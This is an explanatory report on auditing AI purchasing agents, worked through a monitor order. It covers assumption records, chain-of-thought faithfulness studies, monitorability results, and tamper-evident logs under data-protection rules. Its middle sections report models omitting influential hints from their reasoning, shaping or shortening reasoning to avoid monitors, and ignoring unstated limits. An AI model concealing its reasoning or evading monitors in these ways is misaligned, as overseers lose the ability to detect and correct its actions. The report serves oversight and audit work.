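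The result changes if the list also contains the requirement "establish whether the limit includes tax". By comparing a pre-tax price with the limit, the agent treats that question as settled. No tool result answers it, so there is no external evidence. If the agent wrote nothing about tax, the label is "ungrounded", and the report shows a mismatch at the comparison step.

But if the agent wrote "the budget excludes tax" in its reasoning, that sentence can count as internal evidence, so the label becomes "self grounded", which is not a mismatch. An agent that states its guess would therefore have fewer mismatches reported than one that guesses silently. This is because the method is meant to explain an agent's behaviour, not to judge whether the agent was right. A company that uses it for audits should treat "self grounded" as a warning when only a person or a policy can settle the question.

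The lapsed approval would also go undetected, because the memory search returned a note describing B as approved, and a search result counts as external evidence.

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions. A human annotator wrote reference reports for 32 of these traces. Under strict scoring, which penalized any error in a requirement's status, evidence or label, the method reproduced 82% of the reference entries on average. The same model reproduced 6% when asked to write the whole report in one go. The method did less well (64%) on traces that mostly contained the agent's reasoning and had no explicit external tool calls. Human evaluators gave a positive overall rating to 97% of the plain-language explanations based on the method's reports, compared with 31% of those the model wrote directly from the trace.

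These are good results for a method built on a small model, but the human evaluation covers only 12 distinct questions. The questions also have well-defined goals, which leave less room for unstated requirements than an office request does. In these tests, the model drew up the full list of requirements from the question at the start. It is unknown whether the model would include the tax treatment in the list for the monitors, and the method's value for this purchase depends on that. A company can instead supply the list itself, using the fields it already requires for every purchase.

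### Whether agents notice gaps and ask

Asking the employee would have prevented the tax error, but agents seldom ask for clarification. When Wen and colleagues removed all the key details, GPT-5.4 asked in 13–18% of runs, depending on the benchmark. The two smaller research agents asked in at most 2% of runs.

Stating an assumption did not preserve the quality of the answer either. In three of four conditions, quality fell more in runs where the agent stated an assumption than in runs where it did not notice a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice mainly the serious gaps, where a guess is most likely to be wrong. The finding suggests that asking would often have been better, but it does not mean that stating assumptions does harm.

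An agent can notice that information is missing and still not ask for it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task with "xxxx" and let models either act or ask a question. Some responses acknowledged that the task was missing but went ahead anyway.

Agents that do ask questions often ask about the wrong things. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) tested four models on 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. A simulated colleague had facts that were missing from the records. One of these facts was that a worker's certificate for routine nursing checks had lapsed, although the records still listed the worker for them. This closely resembles the problem with supplier B.

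Tang and colleagues calculate how much each missing fact matters. They call this its regret:

regret = the minimum, over all possible plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

The loss is 1 for a plan that nobody can carry out. For any other plan, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. A regret of zero means one plan is best whether or not the fact is true, so there is no point in asking about it.

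The same reasoning applies to the monitors. If B had quoted €160 instead of €189, the total with tax would have been €7,680, and B's offer would have met the limit whether or not it includes tax. At €189, the company can buy from B only if the limit excludes tax.

In the benchmark, many of the facts that matter are paired with a similar-sounding fact that doesn't affect the best plan. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar-sounding ones before they submitted a first plan. When facts were missing, 58–98% of first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5–28% when the models received every fact at the start. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked roughly eight questions per task. On a group of larger tasks, it asked roughly 11 but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

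The test is harder than office work in one way, because the simulated colleague refuses to answer general questions such as "any other constraints?", which a real employee would often answer. But people don't always volunteer what an agent needs. Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the colleague, and 43% of their replies to a wrong plan omitted the fact that would have corrected it. A manager might likewise reject the monitor order as "too expensive" without saying that tax was the problem.

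Missing limits are especially easy to overlook because the agent can finish the job without them. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared complete and incomplete versions of 48 computer tasks and ran them 20,160 times with different models and agent software. When the limits on what the agent could do were vague or missing, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that respected the intended limits fell by 73 points. Nobody had told the agents some of the rules, so this drop does not measure disobedience. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the agents did ask would help them finish more tasks, but most of the violations would remain.

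The tax treatment is a limit of this kind. The order goes through whichever meaning the employee intended, so nothing in the run prompts the agent to stop.

### Writing an assumption entry

An assumption is easier to check if it has its own entry in the record, with four fields. The entries for the two main assumptions in the monitor purchase would look like this.

| Field | Tax treatment | B's approval |
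|---|---|---|
| Content | The €8,000 limit excludes tax | B is an approved supplier on 12 November |
| Basis | None | The memory note found at step 3; the agent did not check the register |
| Consequence if false | The bill of €9,072 is €1,072 over the limit, and B's offer does not qualify | The company must renew the approval or choose another supplier |
| Confirmed | No | No |

The entry should be a statement that is either true or false. "Used the standard tax treatment" is too vague for the employee to confirm or correct.

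The basis field should link to a specific item in the trace. It must also accept "none", because an agent that has to name a basis may cite something irrelevant.

The agent should describe what would change if an assumption were false, with a figure if possible. "May affect cost" would fit almost any assumption about a purchase, so it doesn't help the reader decide which ones to check.

The software should fill in the **Confirmed** field from the employee's reply or the register, with the time and the name of whoever answered. If the agent fills it in, the confirmation is only another declared record. The tax treatment is no longer an assumption once the employee confirms it, but the entry should stay so that an auditor can see when the agent found out.

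The agent needs to record an assumption before acting on it. An entry written after the order helps the auditor but can't prevent the mistake. The software can create the entries that every purchase requires, such as the tax treatment, and leave them unconfirmed. The agent can add any other assumptions it notices.

### Too many assumptions

One objection is that a full list would bury the assumptions that matter. The purchasing agent also assumes that the employee wants new monitors, all of the same model, delivered to the usual office with plugs that fit the local sockets. A manager who received 30 such entries would probably skim them and miss the one about tax. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analyses 700 software tasks with incomplete instructions, similarly warns that asking users too many questions can waste their effort without improving the outcome.

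The objection is right about what people should have to read. Letting the agent pick the important entries is unreliable, because the models that Tang and colleagues tested were only slightly better at finding the facts that mattered than at finding the twins. A better filter, based on their idea of regret, is to show people an unconfirmed assumption only if a different answer would change the decision. For the tax entry, software can check this by adding 20% to €7,560 and comparing the result with €8,000. If the assumption about plugs is wrong, the company can buy adapters without changing supplier.

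Software can't calculate the consequences of some assumptions. For those, the company can keep a short list of details that always need confirmation before the agent spends money, such as the supplier's approval and the delivery address.

The objection is a much weaker reason not to record the other assumptions. They take up little space, and one that seemed trivial at the time may explain a later problem. If the monitors arrive at an office that closed in October, an auditor will want to know where the agent got the address.

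## Deciding how far to rely on stated reasoning

An agent can record an assumption only if it notices that it is making one. A reviewer might look for the assumptions it missed in its stated reasoning (also called its chain of thought), the text a model writes before or while it acts. Suppose that at step 5 of the monitor purchase the model wrote: "B is approved. 40 × 189 = 7,560, under 8,000. Choose B." This text is only a declared record and may leave out or misstate what led the agent to B, even though it looks like a direct view of the decision.

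### From computation to explanation

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by passing numbers through a large network. It produces its reasoning text this way and also reads that text as input for the words that follow. The text can therefore affect an action without fully explaining it. For example, a model choosing between options A and B may write out a sum and use the result later, but the network may have favoured B before the model wrote any reason for choosing it.

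A reviewer also rarely sees the text as the model wrote it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things a reviewer might have access to.

| Material | What it is | For the choice of B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | The numbers inside the network as it runs | A pattern that may represent "B is approved" |
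| Raw reasoning | The text the model writes before it acts | "B is approved. 40 × 189 = 7,560, under 8,000. Choose B." |
| Processed reasoning | A summary or filtered version of that text | "Compared three quotes and selected an approved supplier within budget." |
| Explanation for the user | The account in the final message or report | "I chose B because B is an approved supplier." |

Each step down the table can lose or distort information. Li and colleagues note that a summary may drop hesitation and self-correction, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the raw text had included "the budget probably excludes tax, not sure", the summary in the table would have left out the words the manager most needed. An explanation for the user is even further from the computation, because it may be written to be clear or persuasive.

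Even the raw text can mislead. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways this happens, each of which needs its own test:

- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a plausible justification. Researchers test for this by planting an influence and checking whether the text acknowledges it.
- The model needs to write something in order to work out the answer, but the words do not reflect the work. Researchers alter or remove parts of the text and see whether the answer suffers as expected.
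- The wording carries hidden information. Researchers paraphrase the text, and if performance drops, the exact words were doing work that a reader could not see.

### Advice from Australia and Singapore

Official guidance differs on what an agent's stated reasoning is useful for. Australia's DTA, under its mandatory criterion on explaining decisions, suggests that agencies document an agent's reasoning by using reasoning models and chain of thought, including prompts such as "think step-by-step". Singapore's IMDA, in its advice on training the people who oversee agents, warns that chain of thought is not analogous to human reasoning and may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

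IMDA and DTA would both keep the agent's stated reasoning. IMDA's sample controls include logging the agent's plan and reasoning so that the user can verify them. DTA makes an exception for privacy, allowing agencies to keep an auditable record of the decision instead where the reasoning might reveal personal or sensitive information.

The disagreement is therefore about what a reader may conclude from the model's reasoning. An Australian agency could file that reasoning as its explanation of a purchase and reasonably think it had followed the advice. An overseer trained on IMDA's advice would check the same text, and experiments support IMDA's position.

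### Counting how often models acknowledge a hint

Researchers can't simply read a model's reasons from its internal numbers, so they test its stated reasoning by introducing a known influence on its answer. A 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, cited in IMDA's warning, gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to an answer. When a hint changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so greater length did not indicate that the reasoning was more honest.

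Young then ran a larger version with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and a third to unauthorised access to the answer key. The model switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. A judge model found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of these. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were not reliably higher for larger models.

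Models acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it came from a professor and only 35.5% when it was presented as their own earlier answer. The last kind is the closest to the note about supplier B, which also reached the agent as something it already knew. Answering exam questions is very different from purchasing, but the result is a reason to doubt that an agent will reliably disclose the influence of its memory.

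These percentages depend heavily on method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second grading method, applied to the same 10,276 cases, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. No single number therefore describes how faithful a model's reasoning is, but both studies found that models often left out a hint that had changed their answer.

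A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it may simply be because the prompt asked for one option and not for an account of the choice. Either way, someone who reads only the answer misses most of what the reasoning text would have revealed.

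*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text directly into models' reasoning. In one case, the text told the model to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. As the title indicates, the inserted text changed what the models wrote, and they did not disclose its influence. An agent's later explanation can therefore be wrong about its earlier reasoning.

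### Faithfulness and monitorability

Stated reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. It is faithful if it reports the real causes of an action, and monitorable if a given reader can use it to detect a given problem. If the purchasing agent wrote "skip the register, nobody will check", a reviewer would spot the problem even if the text omitted every other influence on the choice. But "B is approved" might report the agent's reason accurately, and a reviewer who did not know that the approval had lapsed would still see nothing wrong.

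Li and colleagues ran two experiments that show why evidence for one property is not evidence for the other. In the first, a DeepSeek model analysed code for security flaws. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that matched the reasoning step "identify a vulnerability". Removing this pattern changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated step reflected something the model computed.

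A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. They had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the reference answer. Their grades matched a human expert's in 42% of cases, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched in 53%. In one case, all three accepted a coherent account of a memory error that could not have occurred. A second human expert with the same materials agreed with the first moderately well, so the materials contained enough information to grade the analyses better than the jury did.

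In the second experiment, the same DeepSeek model answered factual questions after reading that an expert endorsed a wrong option. A monitor model correctly identified whether the expert had swayed the answer in all 22 test cases. But a rule that used only the final answer would have done equally well, and seven attempts to locate the cause inside the network failed. The monitor's success is therefore little evidence of whether the reasoning was faithful. The samples are small and the models fairly weak. Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors, but even a perfect monitor would not settle whether the reasoning is faithful.

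The most detailed recent figures on monitorability come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Astra carried out tasks, and a second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced it. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or both. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions, which is the main evidence that the reasoning is useful for monitoring.

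However, Astra's reasoning was less revealing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning texts that omitted the evidence a monitor needed, and some were empty or nearly so. In two of the tests, Astra's reasoning was less revealing even when it was long. The planted change shifted Astra's answers in those tests, but the stated rationale appeared unrelated to the change.

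Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI asked models to follow rules about their reasoning text, such as avoiding certain keywords. When the text was roughly 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. When told to think about anything except a quiz question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly. Astra also sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to.

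OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text, so a task that requires long reasoning should leave evidence in what the model writes. But the monitor purchase does not require long reasoning. A capable model could compare three quotes with a budget while writing almost nothing, and the tax assumption would then not appear in the text.

Other laboratories report similar but smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though the model's reasoning remains legible. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier version. The laboratories use different tests, so these findings do not show whose models are easiest to monitor.

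### What laboratories show customers and outside testers

A company that rents a model from a leading laboratory usually can't read the model's raw reasoning. When *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed vendors in May, OpenAI's API returned summaries instead. Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and newer models return it only if the developer asks for it. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic's servers use to continue the conversation.

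Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to customers, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). McCanna, a practitioner who blogs, opened the session logs of Anthropic's coding agent and found a 600-character encrypted signature instead of the reasoning. McCanna advises checking whether logs contain the reasoning before promising anyone an audit trail.

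This limits what a company can do with DTA's advice. If the purchasing agent runs on one of these models, the company can file only a summary, and only if someone turned on summaries before the run. Asking the agent to include its internal reasoning in its answer may not help, because Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse such requests. A company that needs the raw text can use an open-weight model, as Young did.

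Laboratories keep more of the reasoning for themselves and share some of it with selected testers. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions together whenever the model uses tools, both internally and in the products it sells. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it used an older model for one comparison. In a pilot by the evaluation group METR, several developers shared raw reasoning under agreed terms, and Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access. These arrangements are for people who assess a model as a whole, and they don't let the company's auditor obtain the reasoning behind a single order for monitors.

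### The argument for requiring disclosure

Davies and Bearman make a detailed case for more openness. They want developers of the most advanced models to give qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, access to raw reasoning and relevant details of how the model is built. They also want developers to publish measurements of how readable and faithful the reasoning is, how much harmful behaviour monitors miss, and how much the reasoning improves detection. Their argument has five premises:

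1. Reasoning text helps overseers detect harmful behaviour that actions alone do not reveal.
2. This help can shrink gradually as models change.
3. Outsiders cannot track the decline without access to the text or reliable measurements.
4. Developers may hesitate to pay for preserving it if their competitors do not.
5. Disclosure is feasible, and would expose a decline and make it costly to a developer's reputation.

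OpenAI's results support the first two premises. A monitor that sees only actions will often have difficulty distinguishing deliberately poor work from unintentional failure, and Astra's reasoning contained less evidence than its predecessor's. The third premise is mostly right, although the recent declines became public because the laboratories chose to report them. The fourth is plausible but hard to test.

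The fifth is the weakest. Disclosure looks feasible, since Davies and Bearman found that each of their measures had been reported by at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though none reported them all. It is less clear whether disclosure would change much. OpenAI published Astra's decline, drew considerable criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman concede that reputation alone may not be enough.

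The argument also concerns specialists who oversee models, so it does not show that the manager who approves an order should see raw reasoning. The company has a different reason to want access, since it must answer for the purchase and its auditor might find a mistake by reading the reasoning. That reason is good but weaker, because the auditor could answer the main questions more reliably from the supplier register and a confirmed tax field.

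**Privacy.** An agent's reasoning can include personal details that its final answer leaves out. A recruitment agent might mention a candidate's illness while deciding that it is irrelevant. Restricting who can read the reasoning reduces this risk, and DTA's alternative, a separate decision record, avoids showing the reasoning at all. But if the agent writes the decision record, it is still a declared record, and it may omit the illness even if the illness affected the ranking.

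Disclosing a model's reasoning text lets competitors train their own models on it, and can expose dangerous information that the model left out of its answer. Davies and Bearman accept both concerns, so they would limit access to qualified third parties. That resolves the concerns for auditors of models but leaves ordinary customers with summaries.

**Information overload.** In Young's test, the typical length of the reasoning for one multiple-choice question ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, depending on the model. An agent may reason before every tool call, and a manager with a minute to spare cannot read all of it. Software can search the text and pass on the important parts, but it should not be trusted too much, since the jury accepted an impossible memory error. This objection is decisive against putting raw reasoning in an approval request, but it does not justify deleting the text.

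The most serious worry about disclosing a model's reasoning is that disclosure could make the reasoning less candid. If developers penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to hide its intentions while behaving as before. Once customers can read the reasoning, developers have a commercial reason to make it look sensible and polite. One remedy is to leave the raw text alone and have another model write the version that customers see. Anthropic's summaries work this way, and the reasoning model never receives them.

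That separation may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning during training, yet Astra's control over the text grew as training went on. OpenAI is still investigating why. A rule against grading the reasoning would therefore need to be paired with regular measurements of that control. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

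There is a strong case for giving qualified auditors the raw reasoning, and the objections apply mainly to sharing it with anyone else. A company that uses an agent should turn on reasoning summaries where it can and store them with the trace. The manager should get the confirmed facts and open assumptions, without the reasoning text.

### Which questions stated reasoning can answer

A workable rule is to use stated reasoning to find things to check, instrumented records to establish what happened, and reruns to establish what made a difference. Somebody should investigate any problem that appears in the stated reasoning, but finding none there is weak evidence that none exists.

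| Question | What the reasoning can contribute | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent receive the note about B? | A reference to the note | The log of the memory search |
| Was B approved on 12 November? | Nothing beyond what the agent had read | The supplier register |
| Did the note change the choice? | A possible cause to test | Reruns with and without the note |
| Did the agent think about tax? | Good evidence if the text discusses tax, almost none if it doesn't | Often nothing |
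| Did the employee mean the limit to include tax? | Only the agent's guess | The employee or a company policy |
| Did the manager approve before the order? | Nothing | The approval and order logs |

The reasoning is most valuable for the fourth question, because no other record is likely to contain the answer. A log can show that the agent compared €7,560 with €8,000, but not whether it considered tax and dismissed it. If the reasoning contains "probably before tax", the company learns that the agent noticed the gap and went ahead, and can make the agent stop and ask in future. If the agent never noticed, a required tax field is the better remedy.

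The agent's explanation, "I chose B because B is an approved supplier", combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that B was approved, which the register contradicts. The second is that the agent had grounds to think so, which the log supports because it contains the note the agent read. The third is that the approval decided the choice, which neither the explanation nor the log can establish. The company can test this third claim by repeating the run without the note. If the agent still picks B, the real reason may have been the price, and the explanation would be wrong about the cause as well as the approval.

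Stated reasoning is more useful before the agent places the order than afterwards. IMDA suggests prompting an agent to summarise its understanding of the task and ask for clarification before it proceeds. If the agent had written "40 monitors for under €8,000 before tax" and waited for a reply, the employee could have corrected "before tax", whether or not the summary reflected the model's computation.

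## Keeping the record intact, private and long enough

An auditor can use the approval and order logs to check whether the manager approved the monitors before the agent ordered them, but only if nobody has changed the logs since. The company accountable for the purchase also runs the server that stores the logs, so the auditor needs a reason to trust them that doesn't depend on trusting the company.

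### Three levels of assurance

Wang and colleagues distinguish between logged, tamper-evident and attested traces. Software writes a logged trace to an ordinary file or database, and whoever runs the server can edit, delete or reorder entries without anyone noticing. A tamper-evident trace lets a reader detect such changes but does not prevent them. An attested trace also comes with evidence about what produced it. In remote attestation, for example, a protected chip signs a statement of which software is running on a machine, so an auditor can check that the approved recording software wrote the trace.

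An ordinary log is good enough for engineers looking for a fault, since they have no reason to alter it, but it is a weak basis for an audit. Even so, ordinary logs seem to be the norm. Wang and colleagues' main comparison of agent systems has 27 entries, and none of the descriptions they reviewed establishes that traces are tamper-evident or attested. They drew almost entirely on research papers, so commercial products may have protections they did not cover.

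### A hash chain for the monitor purchase

Anyone can recompute a text's hash, a short code that changes if somebody alters the text. SHA-256, a common method, produces 32-byte hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Three entries from the monitor purchase could look like this, with invented four-character codes in place of real hashes.

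| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory search returned the note "B is approved" | None | 3a9f |
| 2 | Manager approved the summary: B, 40 monitors, €7,560 | 3a9f | 7c1e |
| 3 | Order 58213 placed with B for €7,560 | 7c1e | e05a |

Suppose someone later adds "€9,072 with tax" to entry 2, so that the manager appears to have known the full cost. The hash of entry 2 becomes b94d, but entry 3 still contains 7c1e. An auditor who recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch and knows that someone has changed the record, although the hash does not reveal the original text.

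A more careful forger would also replace 7c1e with b94d in entry 3, which changes that entry's own hash from e05a to 2f68. The chain would then be consistent again, and only someone who had kept a copy of e05a could detect the forgery. A hash chain therefore protects against tampering by the company only if someone outside it holds a recent hash.

### Checking one event among 600,000

Suppose the company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day with 60 events each, or 600,000 events. An auditor who holds only the day's last hash would have to work through every later entry in the chain to check that it includes the monitor order, and most of those entries would concern other people.

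A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. The software hashes each event, then repeatedly pairs the hashes and hashes each pair. The first round of pairing leaves 300,000 hashes, the second leaves 150,000, and the twentieth leaves one, called the root. The company gives the root to an outsider.

To prove that the order was in that day's log, the company shows the auditor the order's entry and the hash it was paired with in each round, which is about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 640 bytes. The auditor combines them step by step and checks that the result equals the root. The proof reveals none of the other events, so the company could give it to supplier B without showing B the quotes from A and C.

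Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, cites Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, as an existing use of hash trees. Brömme also writes that publishing one root for a large batch of events costs less and reveals less about a company's activity than publishing a hash for every event, but the protection starts later. If the company publishes a root every hour, someone could alter the 14:31 approval until 15:00 without leaving a trace.

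### What a hash cannot prove

Brömme lists 14 kinds of claim that records of an agent's work might support, and for each gives the mechanism behind it, the conditions it requires, and what it leaves open. The model is conceptual, and Brömme has not tested it on a working system. An auditor examining the manager's approval could easily confuse four of the claims.

| Claim | Mechanism | What it supports | What it leaves open |
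|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Hash | The stored approval matches the one the company committed to | Whether the summary was correct |
| Timing | An outside party holds the hash or root | The approval record existed by 15:00 | When the manager approved the order |
| Origin | Digital signature | Somebody used the manager's key to sign the record | Whether it was the manager, and what they intended |
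| Approval | A record that links the decision to a rule and a role | The company recorded a "yes" under rule P-6 | Whether the manager had the authority and understood the cost |

In the monitor purchase, the order followed the approval by 27 seconds, so both fall under the same hourly root. The root shows that both records existed by 15:00 but not which came first. The chain puts the approval first, but the company's own software wrote the chain and set the clock. To prove the sequence to an outsider, the company has to get an outside timestamp for the approval before it releases the order. That would be excessive for every event but reasonable for large payments.

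Hashing also preserves errors. If faulty software had recorded that the manager approved €9,072, the chain would protect that false entry as well as a true one.

Nor can a chain show that the software recorded everything. If the agent emailed B through a mail account that the logging software did not cover, the log would contain no entry for the email and all the hashes would match. To look for such gaps, Brömme proposes a simple measure of coverage:

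C = M / N

N is the number of events the log should contain, and M is the number of those with at least one valid entry. Suppose the order system lists 200 orders above €1,000 in November, each needing an approval, and the agents' log contains approvals for 196. Then C = M/N = 196/200 = 0.98, and the company has four orders to investigate.

N must come from an independent source, in this case the order system. If the company counted only the approvals in the agents' log, it would find 196 out of 196. Even a coverage of 1 does not show whether the log captured events that nobody expected, such as the email from an unknown account.

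For the same reason, Brömme recommends that the agents being recorded not control the logging software or its keys. If a company uses another agent to audit the log, that agent can also be wrong or compromised. Brömme suggests giving the auditing agent separate keys and having people regularly check a sample of its findings, but acknowledges that this may only move the problem up a level.

### An open-source implementation

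A company can add a hash chain to an agent without building one. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that runs inside an agent and writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. Each line contains the hash of the previous line. The package can also take in OpenTelemetry spans and records from MCP servers, so the company can keep its existing monitoring. Anyone with the file can check it without a key, an account or the vendor's permission.

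To detect a chain that the operator has rebuilt after deleting something, halo-record needs a witness, an outside party that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. For the three entries above, the witness would store "3" and "e05a". The forged chain ending in 2f68 would then fail the check, as would a chain with only two entries. A company that acts as its own witness gives an outside auditor no extra assurance. Kuan, who hopes to fund the project with a hosted witness service, has a commercial interest in making this point, but it is correct.

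For each call, the package stores a hash of each input value and a redacted summary, but never the raw inputs. An auditor with only this file could not read the note about B or the email to B's sales representative. The company would have to keep those texts elsewhere and use the hashes to show that they are unaltered. The package finds what to redact by searching for common formats of passwords and personal data. This search can find a card number, but it can miss a remark about a job applicant's illness because such remarks have no standard format.

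Kuan told Zorz that the users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. He expects demand to grow because insurers have started asking about such records and the AIUC-1 standard requires tamper-evident logging. He also cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which involved about 17,600 agent actions over five days. Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the logs. Hashes could have exposed changes to the surviving logs but could not have restored the rest, so a company also needs a second copy of its record that the agent cannot reach.

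### How much to store, and for how long

Storage costs should rarely limit how long a company keeps its traces. At 2 kilobytes each, 600,000 events a day take up 1.2 gigabytes, or about 220 gigabytes over six months, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A full hash tree adds about 40 megabytes a day. If each of the company's 10,000 daily runs also stored a megabyte of supplier quotes, the six-month total would be about 2 terabytes, which is still manageable for a company operating at that scale.

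The six-month legal minimum for high-risk systems does not apply to the purchasing agent, and it would be too short for this purchase. An auditor who reviewed the 2026 accounts in June 2027 would find that the November traces had expired in May. A better period would last as long as somebody might question the order, for example until the auditors have signed off the year's accounts. Two years of events, without the documents, would need about 880 gigabytes. The outside witness has to keep its hashes for just as long so that people can still check the record.

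### What data-protection authorities want

The stronger reason to limit logs is that they contain personal data. The record of the monitor purchase names the employee, the manager and B's sales representative, and includes the representative's messages and how long the manager took to approve it. EU and UK data-protection law allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and to keep that data only as long as necessary.

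Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD) gives the most specific advice on agents' logs. Its *Agentic artificial intelligence* treats logs as a safeguard because they let an organisation audit an agent's actions and hold people accountable, but they can also turn into "hyper-surveillance" of the people who use the agent. AEPD warns that someone could combine logs from different components into detailed profiles of employees' behaviour, and that attackers could steal personal data from the logs. It advises organisations to record only what traceability and security require, replace names with codes, and set expiry dates. Organisations must also design systems so that people can see, correct or erase their data.

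The warning about profiles partly conflicts with advice from Singapore's IMDA, which suggests tracking how quickly people approve agents' requests. These figures can reveal careless approvals, but an employer could also use them to rank its managers by speed. The company can reduce this risk by looking at approval times for a whole department and examining one manager's times only when investigating a particular order.

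The UK's regulator, the ICO, is still gathering evidence. Its *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report of early thoughts on agents, stresses that organisations remain responsible for the personal data their agents use. It links accountability to being able to trace that use, and suggests that a separate system may be needed to monitor the logs. The ICO also warns that complex data flows can make it hard to find everything an organisation holds about a person who asks for a copy. Detailed records can threaten data protection, but they can also support it, because a good trace makes such requests easier to answer.

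In October, Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The regulator then asked for evidence on agents by 20 November to inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Tamper-evident logs were among the topics of its 30 questions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The code is therefore likely to address such logs, but they are not yet a requirement.

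Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies in the EU, has concentrated on what companies do with the data that agents collect. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages their agents could read, and have now committed not to. It points out that people who write to an agent's user probably don't know that the agent can read their messages. B's sales representative could be in this position if the email agent did not identify itself. The statement covers training, not logs, but a vendor that trained its models on logs of private messages would raise the same concern.

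### Redaction, access tiers and deleted keys

Suppose B's sales representative asks the company to erase their messages. The company can refuse in some cases, for example if it needs the messages for a legal claim. If it agrees and simply deletes the entry, the hash chain breaks, and an auditor can't tell a lawful erasure from a cover-up. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem that minimising what a trace contains can remove the material someone needs to verify it.

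A company can plan for this by leaving personal data out, restricting who sees them, or making them unreadable later.

| Measure | How it works for the email to B | Remaining privacy risk | Cost to a later investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The software removes the name and message before storing the entry | Low | Permanent: nobody can check what the email agent told B |
| Access tiers | The company stores the full text, but an auditor needs approval to open it | A thief or dishonest administrator could read everything | Some delay |
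| Deleting encryption keys | The software encrypts the text, and the company later deletes the key | High until the company deletes the key, then low | None before deletion; afterwards, nobody can read the text |

Redaction protects privacy best but hinders investigators most, because the company has to guess in advance what nobody will need. It can safely redact passwords, since no investigation needs them. The text of the email is harder to decide on, because it is the only evidence of whether the email agent promised B an order when it was only allowed to ask questions. Replacing names with codes, and storing the list of codes elsewhere, hinders an investigator much less. Replacing a value with a plain hash gives little protection if the value is easy to guess. A competitor who obtained the hash of B's price could hash every whole number of euros from 1 to 1,000 and find the match at 189.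 Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

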